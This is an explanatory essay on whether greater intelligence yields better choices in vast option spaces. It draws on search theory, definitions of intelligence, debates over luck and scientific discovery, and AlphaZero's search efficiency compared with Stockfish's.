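# Does greater intelligence guarantee better choices among very many options?

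## Option spaces, search and what intelligence means here

An option space is the set of all combinations of choices open to a decision-maker. An engineer designing a turbine, a mathematician looking for a proof and a government planning a research programme each pick one combination from such a space, which is usually far too large to check one by one. People disagree about how much intelligence helps with this choice, and the answer affects what to expect of a superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual domain. If greater intelligence reliably leads to better choices, a superintelligence should find designs and plans that people have overlooked for generations. Its advantage would be smaller if good choices also depend on luck, on ideas nobody has yet had, or on experiments that thinking cannot replace.

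### How choices multiply

Each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations, so ten decisions give 1,024 and thirty give 2^30, or about a billion. A computer that examines a billion options a second could check all the combinations for thirty decisions in about a second. The number of possible orderings grows faster. Suppose a salesman wants the shortest round trip through 20 cities. The starting city doesn't affect the length of the trip, the other 19 can be visited in 19! orders (19 × 18 × 17 × ... × 1), and reversing a route doesn't change its length. That leaves 19!/2, or about 6 × 10^16, routes, which the same computer would need about two years to measure. With 25 cities it would need about ten million years, because the five extra cities multiply the number of routes by about five million.

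Mathematicians call this growth combinatorial explosion. Faster hardware does little against it. A machine a thousand times as fast would check the 20-city routes in 17 hours but would still need almost ten thousand years for 25 cities. Extra rules can also leave a vast number of options. There are about 5.5 × 10^27 ways to fill a nine-by-nine grid so that each digit appears once in every row and column. Sudoku also requires each digit to appear once in every three-by-three box. Only about one grid in 830,000 meets that requirement, but that still leaves 6.7 × 10^21 grids.

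Finding the shortest route for a delivery round is an NP-hard problem (at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly), but dispatchers find decent routes every day by ignoring most of the possible ones.

### Generators, evaluators and heuristics

A search is any process that considers candidates from an option space and returns one of them. Its generator proposes candidates, and its evaluator scores them, accurately or not. A checker is an automatic and reliable evaluator, such as a program that verifies a proof line by line.

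Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, based a theory of intelligence on generating and testing possible solutions. Their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (Newell and Simon, 1976) defines stating a problem as supplying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and solving it as generating something that passes the test. People often have the test without a good generator. Any beginner can recognise checkmate, but nobody has a generator that produces only winning moves, so chess players propose plausible moves and judge them by approximate and often mistaken measures.

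A heuristic makes this workable. It is a rule or learned judgment about where to look first, and it is not guaranteed to be right. Suppose a generator proposes 30 continuations at each of six steps, which gives 30^6, or 729 million, possible end points. A heuristic that keeps only the three most promising continuations at each step cuts this to 3^6, or 729. But if the best line begins with a move the heuristic discarded, the search will never find it.

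In their heuristic search hypothesis, Newell and Simon proposed that computer programs and human minds alike solve problems by generating candidate structures and modifying them until one passes a test. The task of intelligence, they wrote, is to "avert the ever-present threat of the exponential explosion of search". They generalised the hypothesis from twenty years of experiments but had not proved it. Some of their evidence came from chess, where grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred branches, while the programs of the day sometimes grew trees of a million or more. Grandmasters could search so little because they remembered something like 50,000 patterns on the board, each linked to a suitable action.

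Sometimes knowledge removes the need to search. One way to solve AX + B = CX + D is to try numbers for X until one fits. Someone who knows algebra can instead move CX to the left and B to the right, then divide by A − C, without trying any wrong candidates. A change of representation can also remove the need to search. In one puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the solver must decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62. Trying every arrangement would take, in Newell and Simon's phrase, "heavenly patience". But the dominoes can't cover the board, because each one covers one square of each colour and the two missing squares are the same colour.

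Newell and Simon concluded that the amount of search does not measure the amount of intelligence. They also thought brute force was an unpromising route to good chess, which proved too pessimistic. Three decades later, Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, treated chess as a game that brute-force search had largely mastered. Enough computation can substitute for a selective generator, at least where each evaluation takes very little of it.

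The 1976 lecture describes a space where solutions are scattered at random, so that no information exists that would let any generator beat a random one. No searcher then shows more intelligence than another, though one may have better luck. Intelligence helps only if the space has some pattern, the searcher can detect it, and the generator can change its proposals accordingly. A well-made combination lock comes close to the random case, and greater intelligence doesn't reduce the number of tries needed to open it. Route planning has much more pattern, since neighbouring cities usually belong next to each other on a good tour. Intelligence therefore cannot guarantee better choices in every conceivable option space. The open questions are how much pattern the important spaces contain and how much of it only a more capable searcher could use.

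Writers on AI disagree about whether human-style thinking counts as search. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* reserves the word for processes that evaluate a number of candidates and return the best. Human problem solvers, who may weigh a few dozen possibilities, hardly qualify under this definition. John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, replied in the discussion that a search is any general method that takes in an objective and returns a plan that scores well on it. In his view, people working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. The disagreement is largely verbal, but it can cause confusion. The claim that intelligence consists of search seems absurd if search means trial and error, but close to a truism if it has Wentworth's meaning. His broader sense suits option spaces better, because a useful analogy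 also determines which candidates are considered at all.

### Ability, skill and success

Psychologists mostly use "intelligence" to mean a general ability. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this correlation the g-factor, and standard intelligence tests estimate it. Raw capability is the corresponding idea for any system, human or machine, and means the general problem-solving ability it shows across many kinds of task.

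Search skill is narrower than intelligence. It is the ability to find good candidates in a particular option space within a given budget. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue had enormous search skill, but only in chess. Legg and Hutter remark that if the rules of chess had changed, Garry Kasparov would still have been a formidable player, while Deep Blue would have been useless until engineers reworked it.

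People's abilities are uneven too, though less so. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, a review of experiments on the traveling salesman problem leads Chollet (2019) to report that people find nearly optimal short tours through small sets of cities, in time that grows roughly in proportion to the number of cities. When asked for the longest tour instead, people did worse than one of the simplest heuristics, which is to go each time to the farthest city not yet visited. The option space is the same in both tasks. Chollet attributes the difference to the overlap between finding a short path and navigation, for which evolution equipped human perception.

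Success in the world depends on luck and resources as well. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" The player wins the note by saying yes and loses it by saying no. After a dozen notes, any sensible player has settled on yes. The player does not know that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Yes is the intelligent answer given what the player knows, but someone not intelligent enough to have noticed the pattern might say no and live.

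### Definitions that build good choices in, and definitions that do not

Legg and Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They distilled the phrase from dozens of older definitions, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks it among the closest to a consensus. They also gave it a mathematical form. An agent π acts in an environment μ, which sends back observations and rewards. The expected total reward is V(π, μ), and the environments are such that this total never exceeds 1. The agent's universal intelligence is then

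Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments of this kind and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count for most. Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decision-making but rejects this appeal to simplicity.

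Under such a definition, a more intelligent agent must choose better on the weighted average, because an agent that chose worse would count as less intelligent. This does not guarantee a better result in every case. Υ is a sum, so the agent with the higher total may still do worse in a particular environment, possibly the one that somebody cares about. V is an expectation, so the better agent can also lose on a particular occasion, as the player with the $10 notes did.

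Chollet instead defines a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over some scope of tasks, after allowing for its prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising between tasks. If two systems have similar prior knowledge and similar practice on tasks they did not know in advance, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill. Skill is only the output of intelligence, and developers can raise it as far as they like on any one task by building in knowledge of that task, without making the system more intelligent. A slow learner that knows an option space well can therefore choose better there than a quick learner that doesn't, so whether intelligence improves a given choice has to be settled by observation.

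The current version of this idea is a benchmark, ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It is a set of small games without instructions, in which the player must work out even what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions a player needs on first meeting a game, compared with how many people need. Blind trial and error therefore lowers the score, but the amount of reasoning between moves isn't counted.

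Both definitions have critics. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) calls Legg and Hutter's infeasible because its domain includes every computable environment, and Chollet's inconsistent because Chollet grants that human cognition is general only "in a limited sense". It favours measuring intelligence by speed of adaptation to new tasks. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) compared definitions of artificial general intelligence based on performance, psychological testing and the learning of skills, and concluded that they "are three quantities". The paper tested five families of definition on the claim that current systems are already generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on performance supported the claim.

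None of these definitions is uniquely right, but some would settle the question by definition because they count good choices as part of intelligence. Testing whether intelligence improves choices requires a measure of intelligence that is separate from those choices. Raw capability is suitable because an observer can estimate it from many other tasks and then examine the choices made in the option space of interest.

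### Counting selection in bits

The quality of a choice needs a measure as well. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed one that works in any space with a preference order: Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, counts how small a target the searcher hit. If the space holds N options, and M of them are at least as good as the one selected (counting that one), the selection amounts to

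log2(N / M) bits.

Each additional bit halves the fraction of options that are at least as good as the one chosen. Choosing one of the best thousand out of 10^12 options means choosing from the top billionth, which takes about 30 bits. Picking the single shortest tour takes about 56 bits for 20 cities and 78 for 25.

Someone who draws options at random, judges them without error and keeps the best needs roughly a billion draws to reach 30 bits, and each further bit doubles that number. A heuristic that contributes ten bits therefore helps as much as making about a thousand times as many draws.

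The measure records how rare an option is but not how much better it is than the alternatives. *How to measure optimisation power* describes a hypothetical AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better, and remarks that such an AI is nothing to fear. If the best billion options in a space are worth nearly the same, the last 30 bits of selection add almost no value. An unreliable evaluator can also give a one-in-a-billion score to an option that is quite ordinary.

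Readers of Yudkowsky's essay raised further objections. The formula leaves out the number of trials, so a lucky draw and a wise choice of the same option get the same score. Wealth and power also let people reach improbable goals. A searcher that climbs the only hill in a landscape gets as many bits as one that finds the highest peak among many, although the second task seems harder. Yudkowsky replied to this last point that difficulty depends on who is searching, and that a count of outcomes was never meant to measure it. The essay also describes intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which includes breadth and resources used, rather than equating it with bits in one domain.

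A more recent measure directly includes the resources a search uses. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) divides the resources a random walk would need to reach a goal by those the organism actually uses, then takes the base-10 logarithm. The paper applies this to amoeboid cells that follow chemical traces and to flatworms that regrow their heads after exposure to barium. By its estimates, these simple living systems beat a random walk by factors from two hundred to a sextillion (10^21), or roughly 8 to 70 bits. We therefore learn little about a system from a huge advantage over random search, since flatworm tissue may have one too. For a superintelligence, the useful comparison is with other capable searchers. Subtracting one searcher's score from another's gives this comparison, because the random baseline cancels and leaves the logarithm of the ratio of the resources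 they use.

### A question that evidence could answer

A testable version of the question is how much raw capability raises the quality of the option a searcher picks on a given budget of time, money, computation or experiments. The budget has to be specified because a program that checks every option on a finite list will eventually find the best one if it has a sound evaluator and unlimited tries. Legg and Hutter similarly observe that trying a vast number of solutions may succeed in the very long run without much intelligence.

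In *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, Yang and Cao (2026) describe an experiment that illustrates how such a measurement might work. They used one language model to generate candidates for twelve tasks, each of which involved improving a program's measured performance. Every run had the same evaluator and a budget of 500 evaluations, and only the rule for choosing which candidate to develop next differed. The rules included refining each candidate greedily, keeping a shortlist, exploring a tree and maintaining an evolving population. Yang and Cao recorded the best score so far after each evaluation and averaged these scores over the whole budget, so early finds counted for more.

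None of the four rules was best in every case. The shortlist often improved fastest at first, and the evolving population did best where faulty edits tended to crash the program. The ranking also depended on the budget. On one task, the shortlist reached good results sooner, but greedy refinement reached the highest final score. A fifth rule, which shifted evaluations towards whichever lines of search were still improving, averaged 0.780, compared with 0.718 for the best fixed rule, on a scale where 1 is the best score any run achieved on the task. The gain was modest, but search skill can evidently change while the underlying model stays the same.

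Yang and Cao held capability constant and varied the method. Measuring how much greater intelligence helps requires the reverse, comparing more and less capable searchers on equal budgets. That comparison needs caution, because on several tasks in their study even the strongest rules stopped improving. Yang and Cao suggest that the model may have been unable to express the idea it needed next. Searching the same space faster cannot find a solution that the generator would never propose. Such a solution is an unknown unknown for the searcher, which cannot deliberately look for an option it cannot yet describe.

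This question has three competing answers. The first is that the best discoveries often depend on luck and on ideas that no amount of intelligence can produce on demand. The second is that intelligence is what makes searches short, so a much more capable system would need far fewer tries. The third is that data, experiments and inherited knowledge limit the pace of discovery, however intelligent the searcher is.

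## The view that discovery depends on luck and on ideas intelligence cannot summon

In 2011 Alexander Kruel, writing as XiXiDu, published *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* on the discussion site LessWrong. An intelligence explosion is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. Kruel thought people who worried about one were treating intelligence as a "cornucopia" of new ideas without asking where the ideas would come from.

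### Kruel's argument

The argument has four main premises:

1. Intelligence is a searchlight for unknown unknowns. It may reveal an option that nobody had thought of, but it isn't a solution in itself.
2. Nothing shows that the reach of the light grows faster than the distance between discoveries. Each advance may leave the next one farther away and more expensive to reach.
3. Evolution and intelligence both need luck for genuine novelty. Intelligence can plan, experiment and copy what works elsewhere, but an improvement within known concepts is different from the discovery of an unknown unknown.
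4. A noisy, distractible mind may find what a focused optimiser misses, because distraction leads it off the path that the evidence recommends.

Kruel adds that a dramatic improvement in intelligence would itself require finding unknown unknowns. A system can't count on finding them just because it is clever, so Kruel sees no justification for thinking the probability of an intelligence explosion is easily above 1%. On this account, even Einstein was lucky to live when earlier discoveries had made great ones possible.

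The searchlight premise follows from the definition of an unknown unknown, but a searcher may still be able to raise the odds of coming across one. For example, the first people to put lake water under a microscope could not have described beforehand what they would see, but they had picked a promising place to look.

Whether a searcher's reach grows faster than the distance to the next discovery is an empirical question. Suppose each discovery multiplies reach by a and distance by b. After n discoveries, the ratio of reach to distance has changed by a factor of (a/b)^n. If a is 1.2 and b is 1.1, the ratio doubles after about eight discoveries, and each discovery is easier than the last. If the values are swapped, the ratio halves after about eight discoveries. Kruel estimates neither number, so the post identifies an assumption that believers in an intelligence explosion need to defend but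 gives little reason to think it false.

The premise about luck could be conceptual or empirical, depending on what "genuine novelty" means. If a discovery is genuinely novel only when nobody could have worked towards it, then such discoveries depend on luck by definition, but how many important discoveries are genuinely novel in this sense remains an open question. If the phrase means discoveries that transformed a field, historians can check how many were accidental. Kruel asks how much of what we know came from luck but does not answer.

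The claim about noisy minds is empirical too, and Kruel offers it only as a possibility, though some cases lend it some support. Ian Leslie, in the newsletter *The Ruffian*, suggests that Faraday found the electromagnetic field partly because a Christian belief in an orderly creation led him to expect unity among apparently separate forces. Kepler had a mystical conviction about the central place of the sun. Evidence alone would not have justified either starting point. But a conviction that guides someone's work for years is close to the opposite of distraction, and Leslie compares such convictions to search heuristics, which engineers can build into a machine, along with randomness. One commenter on Kruel's post asked why a superintelligent system couldn't consider the idea that noise helps, give it the probability it deserves and experiment with it. If noise does help discovery, a capable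 designer could build searchers that use it.

### Being smart and having new ideas

In *Beyond Smart*, the start-up investor Paul Graham (2021) separates intelligence from discovery without relying on luck. He argues that Einstein was special because he had important new ideas, though most people would say it was because he was really smart. In Graham's view, being very smart was only a precondition for having those ideas. Universities and research laboratories contain many smart people who don't achieve much. Graham also asks readers whether they would rather be really smart but discover nothing, or be less smart but discover a lot. Anyone who chooses the second accepts that intelligence and discovery are different.

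According to Graham, the missing ingredients include an obsessive interest in a topic, independent-mindedness, skill at writing, the right colleagues and enough sleep. People can cultivate many of these, so developers might also be able to build them into a machine, and some, such as sleep, matter only to humans. Both points weaken the essay's support for Kruel. Graham also doesn't fully separate intelligence from these ingredients, since he would be reluctant to call someone smart who was not independent-minded. Part of the gap between intelligence and new ideas may therefore be a gap between intelligence and what tests measure.

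Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar distinction for AI in 2025. He argued that science needs fewer A+ students who can answer every question and more B students who question what everyone else has missed. As a remedy, he proposed testing whether models can challenge their own training data and ask questions that open up new research. Like Graham, Wolf described a missing skill and gave no reason to think that machines could never acquire it.

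### Prediction within a framework

In his essay *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* (Asimov Press, 2026), Alvin Djajadikerta argues that a system might become extremely capable and still miss the ideas that matter most. Developers train most machine-learning systems to reduce prediction error on a dataset whose variables somebody has chosen in advance. More data and computation improve the predictions, but a new scientific framework often depends on a variable that nobody has recorded.

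Djajadikerta's main example is William Farr, a physician who mapped cholera deaths in Victorian London. Farr found that mortality was highest in low-lying districts and concluded that noxious vapours collected there. The pattern was real, but those districts were also closer to the contaminated Thames. An AI trained on Farr's records could have predicted which neighbourhoods the next outbreak would hit hardest. It could not have inferred from them that a waterborne microorganism caused the disease, because the records described air and elevation. Similarly, an AI could use breeders' records to make excellent predictions about offspring without discovering the gene.

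This argument limits what anyone can learn from a fixed set of records, but a more intelligent searcher need not rely on those records alone. Pasteur and Koch used microscopes and culture dishes to make new observations. A system that could order new measurements might also do this if it had some reason to suspect that the existing ones were inadequate.

Djajadikerta also argues that systems that generate scientific ideas have to score them, and that the easiest standard to apply is agreement with existing science. A radical new framework would tend to score badly. Experiments may not settle the matter quickly. Lorentz's theory, which kept the ether as a medium for light, and Einstein's special relativity at first explained the known data about equally well. Simplicity and analogy are also imperfect guides, since J. J. Thomson's plum pudding model of the atom had both and was wrong. This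 problem is harder for a superintelligence than the limits of old records, because generating better ideas doesn't help if the evaluator rejects the best ones.

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, applies the argument to general relativity in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). Zahavy distinguishes induction (finding a rule in many cases), deduction (working out what a rule implies) and abduction (inventing an explanation for something surprising). When Einstein began work on general relativity, Newton's theory of gravity had almost no errors left to correct. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that inertial and gravitational mass are equal. The one known anomaly was a small shift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system trained to reduce prediction error would have had almost no error to reduce, so its training would not have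 pushed it to rethink space and time.

Zahavy concludes that large language models are structurally incapable of the abductive jump, but concedes that a modern system could plausibly notice that the constant speed of light in Maxwell's equations conflicts with Newton's absolute time. A searcher can use such a contradiction between two successful theories to decide where to look, even when the data contain no anomaly. Zahavy argues that noticing the conflict is different from resolving it, and suggests that AI needs models that simulate the physical world. So even on Zahavy's account, the obstacle is specific to one kind of machine, and a different design might remove it.

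Experiments with planetary orbits show that a model's design can affect what it learns. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained a model that predicted the paths of planets accurately, but its predictions of forces yielded a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the model received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated starting codes, so the model had to learn which points were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. Their model then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent forces.

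This general type of model can infer forces from curves. But Liu and colleagues knew what they were looking for. They gave the model a shorter record of past positions because, in Newton's mechanics, the next position depends only on the last two when the time steps are small. Someone trying to discover those laws before Newton could not have used them to make that choice.

AI's record up to mid-2026 fits the sceptical view, though it doesn't show why. In *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) list physics discoveries in which AI produced new solutions or equations, but put a question mark where an AI-made mathematical framework would go. They attribute the trend largely to human incentives, since the most visible projects have optimised for prediction. In August, *Quo Vadis?* (2026) likewise described AI's greatest successes as solutions to specific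 problems within established frameworks. AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems that autumn, but people had already posed those problems, so the solutions count against the sceptical view only to the extent that they needed new concepts.

Measuring this ability is difficult. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026) describes evaluation of such exploratory work as limited, and cites a comparison in which raters judged ideas from language models significantly more novel than human ideas but slightly less feasible. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether an AI system can independently rediscover known breakthroughs. According to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity.

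In 1907, Einstein realized that acceleration mimics gravity, and he soon published the idea. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would therefore start with the idea that Zahavy thinks a language model could not produce. To test whether a system could come up with it, the training data would have to stop before 1907.

### Does calling it luck explain anything?

Several readers of Kruel's post thought that "luck" was no explanation. One called the label "vaguely accurate" but complained that it turns discovery into a black box, a fault Kruel had found in believers in an intelligence explosion. To find a distant digit of pi, this reader argued, a patient calculator can work through all the digits, while an intelligent one looks for a method that takes about a minute. The example shows that intelligence can replace many steps, but it is a weak objection to Kruel because someone who wants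 a digit of pi already knows what to look for.

Another commenter did not accept that innovation is random noise, because the rate of new technology has grown so much and a lot of it comes from analysing known physical laws. But they granted that many foundational steps, such as the acceptance of the scientific method, look like luck. This is close to Kruel's distinction between improvements within known concepts and genuine novelty.

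A commenter said separately that more innovation happens where there are more scientists, and where they have higher IQs, more time for research and closer contact with one another. The link with the number of scientists is compatible with pure luck. If every year of a researcher's work carries the same small chance of a breakthrough, doubling the number of researchers doubles the expected number of breakthroughs, just as buying twice as many lottery tickets doubles the expected number of wins. Only the link with ability would be evidence against pure luck, and the commenter offered no data on it. Even if that link exists, it may arise partly because able people get places in better laboratories.

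One reader pointed instead to diminishing returns. Some major research universities now have more scientists than existed at any point in the 19th century, yet we don't constantly get ideas as big as evolution or Maxwell's equations. This fits Kruel's suspicion that the distance between discoveries grows. Someone replied that society still pays large numbers of scientists, so important things must remain to be found. But small, useful improvements could be enough to justify their salaries.

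Even if discovery did depend on luck, a machine would have an advantage. As one commenter observed, evolution arrived at intelligence by trial and error, and a machine could use the same method faster. Speed and extra copies would give it more tries, and so more chances to get lucky. The need for luck would hold it back only where each try requires something that more thinking can't supply, such as a slow experiment.

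Kruel also asked why no learning algorithm had taught itself chess from nothing but the rules. AlphaZero, the program in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), has since done so, reaching a superhuman level within 24 hours. This removes one piece of Kruel's evidence, but the argument about frameworks still stands, because every chess game ends with a result the program can learn from, while it may take years to find out whether a new scientific theory is right.

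### No guarantee, or little advantage

The sceptical view has a weak and a strong form. In the weak form, no amount of intelligence guarantees a particular discovery. This follows almost directly from the idea of an unknown unknown, and Graham's argument requires only this claim. Djajadikerta doesn't go much further, arguing that stronger general reasoning may not produce new frameworks by default, but that deliberate design could improve the chances.

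The strong claim is that greater intelligence gives a searcher little advantage in finding the options that matter. Kruel's searchlight analogy does not establish this. Whether progress accelerates depends on whether the light's reach grows faster than the distance to new discoveries, but a searcher with a brighter light still sees farther than another in the same place. A superintelligence might never set off an intelligence explosion and still choose much better than people do. The strong claim would need evidence that more capable searchers do hardly any better with the same resources.

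A small test reported in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), by the British research funding agency ARIA, gives some evidence against this view. Language models explored five invented worlds, each with about five hidden rules unlike those on Earth. In each world, the models had three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours to experiment. Newer models generally found more rules than older ones. GPT-5.5 found all five in the chemistry world, where Gemini 3.5 Flash found two, but Gemini found every relationship in the causal world and GPT-5.5 missed one. ARIA counted only the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules, and because it supplied the instruments, the models did not face Farr's problem of having recorded the wrong things. Even with these advantages, there were rules in the ecology, physics and genetics worlds that no model found.

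## The view that intelligence is what makes search short

Yudkowsky holds that a mind is powerful when it can reach very small targets in very large spaces in few tries. *Optimization* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives the example of a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10^29 atoms. Hardly any arrangement of those atoms is a vehicle, and trying arrangements at random, at the fastest conceivable rate, would take many times the age of the universe to produce even a cart. Toyota's engineers found one of the rare arrangements that work as a car in a practical number of attempts, although some other arrangements of the same atoms would be faster or safer.

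An exhaustive search would eventually find the same car, so Yudkowsky proposes dividing a searcher's optimisation power, measured in bits, by the resources it uses. This treats memory and processing speed as resources used rather than as signs of intelligence. If two programs both find a one-in-a-billion design, one after a thousand tries and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent in this sense. He also requires intelligence to be broad; for example, a beaver builds good dams but can't build a hive, whereas a person can study both and build either.

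This view allows some trial and error. In the discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI*, a list of predictions about artificial general intelligence, one commenter suggested that combinatorial explosion puts a soft limit on intelligence, because any mind must eventually find the best answer by trying things, as evolution does. The reply was that machine learning already lets drug and materials researchers run far fewer experiments, and that a superintelligence could make further attempts where needed, though many fewer than a person would. Someone objected that people usually claim it would succeed on the first attempt. That is a much stronger claim, and Yudkowsky's account of intelligence doesn't depend on it.

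### How thinking replaces trials

A lock with six dials of ten digits has a million combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a burglar needs at most 60 tries, because he can solve the dials one at a time. Splitting a problem into parts shortens the search this much only when the searcher can test the parts separately. If the right digit on one dial depended on the settings of the others, much of this reduction would disappear.

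Wentworth describes several such methods in *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), using a trip to the grocery store as one example. A busy person who lives among many shops starts with the calendar, because free time is the tightest constraint, and then picks a shop near whatever comes before or after the free slot. Frozen food has to go home quickly, so a slot at the end of the day is better. Each step rules out a huge number of complete itineraries that the shopper never looks at. The shopper also reasons about a few abstract features, such as time and place, and leaves the exact route until later.

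Another method is to solve a relaxed problem, which means ignoring some of the constraints. In a maze, ignoring the walls makes the shortest path a straight line, and the length of that line helps decide which direction to try first. On a road map, straight-line distance can also rule out routes. Suppose a driver already knows a route of 1,000 km. A partial route that has covered 700 km and is still 400 km from the destination in a straight line must total at least 1,100 km, so the driver can discard every way of completing it without losing the best route.

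Searchers can also reuse solutions. Someone who has worked out how to drive from Los Angeles to Sacramento can use that route when planning a trip to Seattle. Wentworth adds that useful heuristics tend to depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For a person short of time, "find a free slot first" works for meetings, holidays and exercise. This matters for Yudkowsky's claim about breadth because it explains how a searcher could do well at goals it has never pursued.

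Leon Lang, a commenter, doubted that these methods remove trial and error. A program that lists the shops open at six o'clock still has to search a database of shops, and a person has to know which constraints are safe to ignore. Wentworth answered that trying candidates blindly is fine once the subproblem is small, and that most of the work lies in making it small. Lang's point about knowing what to ignore is harder to answer, because that knowledge may itself come from long experience.

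A model of the world lets a searcher test the remaining options without carrying them out. An engineer who calculates that a bridge would collapse avoids the expense of building it to find out. Chimpanzees can do something similar in an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, quoted on the forum page *Feature request for the Nonlinear Library*. The experimenter locks food in a transparent box, puts the key in another transparent box, and continues the chain through five boxes. A second chain of five boxes leads to nothing. Chimpanzees can learn to choose the key that starts the chain leading to food. An animal that traces the chains by eye doesn't have to open any boxes to learn where they go. But a model saves trials only to the extent that it is accurate, and a design that works in a bad model may still fail when somebody builds it.

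### Evolution and engineering

Evolution searches with almost none of these methods. It varies existing organisms blindly and keeps what reproduces. In *Surprised by Brains*, Yudkowsky imagines a sceptic who has only seen evolution at work, knows that it takes millions of years to search the space of designs, and sees no reason why brains should do it faster. A commenter on *10 quick takes about AGI* makes the same point with internal combustion engines and processors, which billions of years of blind variation never produced. Someone who didn't know that people had built them might guess that a modern processor would take an impossible amount of trial and error.

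Speed is only part of the difference. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017), Yudkowsky notes that natural selection never gave an animal steel bones or wheels for limbs. Evolution would have to reach such designs through a series of small changes, and no easy series leads to them. Engineers can work through useless intermediate designs on paper and build only the finished one. Blind variation might never have produced a car, however long it continued.

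The comparison shows that the number of trials a design requires depends on the searcher as well as on the option space. It is weaker evidence about how much intelligence contributes, because natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants and was never selecting for processors. On problems common to both, such as flight, engineers have had some spectacular successes, but Yudkowsky acknowledges that they can't yet build a butterfly.

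Engineers also use the results of other people's trials. A commenter on *Optimization* thought he could build a motor vehicle with a workshop, a junkyard and the internet, but on a desert island would probably manage only a litter, or perhaps a wooden bicycle. Yudkowsky agreed that a nuclear power plant takes "an economy and a history of science", and said this was partly why he speaks of optimisation processes rather than individual optimisers. So the searcher that outdid evolution was a civilisation with centuries of recorded failures. Those centuries are far shorter than evolution's billions of years, and learning from the failures took understanding. But the comparison can't separate the contribution of the engineers' intelligence from that of the earlier results they used. It also doesn't show how much a mind above the human level would gain, because the step from no intelligence to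 human intelligence may have brought most of the benefit.

### AlphaZero

Chess allows a cleaner comparison, because programs play by fixed rules and researchers can count the positions they examine. Stockfish, a leading conventional program in 2017, scored each position with a formula based on features that people had chosen, and searched enormous numbers of continuations. AlphaZero replaced the formula with a neural network that assigns a probability to each legal move and estimates the result of the game. Its search favours moves with a high probability, a high estimated value and few previous visits. The developers trained the network to match both the moves that the search preferred and the final results of the games, so it learned to suggest immediately the moves that had previously taken 800 simulated continuations to find.

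*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. With a minute for each move, AlphaZero won 28 of 100 games and drew the rest. *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) reports a longer match, with three hours a side plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost six, examining about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. The developers also gave AlphaZero less time than Stockfish. Chess.com's *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that AlphaZero stayed clearly ahead with a tenth of Stockfish's time, when it examined roughly one position for every 10,000 that Stockfish did. Stockfish began to outscore it only with 30 times as much time.

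These figures leave out the trials AlphaZero made before the match. It played 44 million training games in nine hours. If a game averaged 100 moves, counting both sides, that comes to about 3.5 trillion simulations. Stockfish could examine as many positions in 14 hours, or in 840 moves at a minute each. Within about 20 games, therefore, the positions AlphaZero saved by searching less would outnumber those it had examined in training. The comparison is less favourable to AlphaZero in total computation, because its network needed much more computation per position than Stockfish's formula, and the training games alone occupied 5,000 specialised chips. But Stockfish's formula also relied on decades of human play and tuning, which this comparison doesn't count.

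Grandmasters search even less, as Newell and Simon noted. According to VentureBeat, Hassabis told reporters that AlphaZero is less efficient than grandmasters. AlphaZero is still a much stronger player. Making few tries is a sign of intelligence only when the resulting choices are equally good.

Stockfish's developers later adopted neural networks too, but used a different, much smaller kind from computer shogi that can evaluate positions quickly enough for a fast search. In version 16.1, they removed the last of the handcrafted formula and relied entirely on such networks. Better evaluation continued to reduce the computation needed. By the developers' figures, upgrading from Stockfish 14 to Stockfish 17 could provide analysis of about the same quality at least six times as fast.

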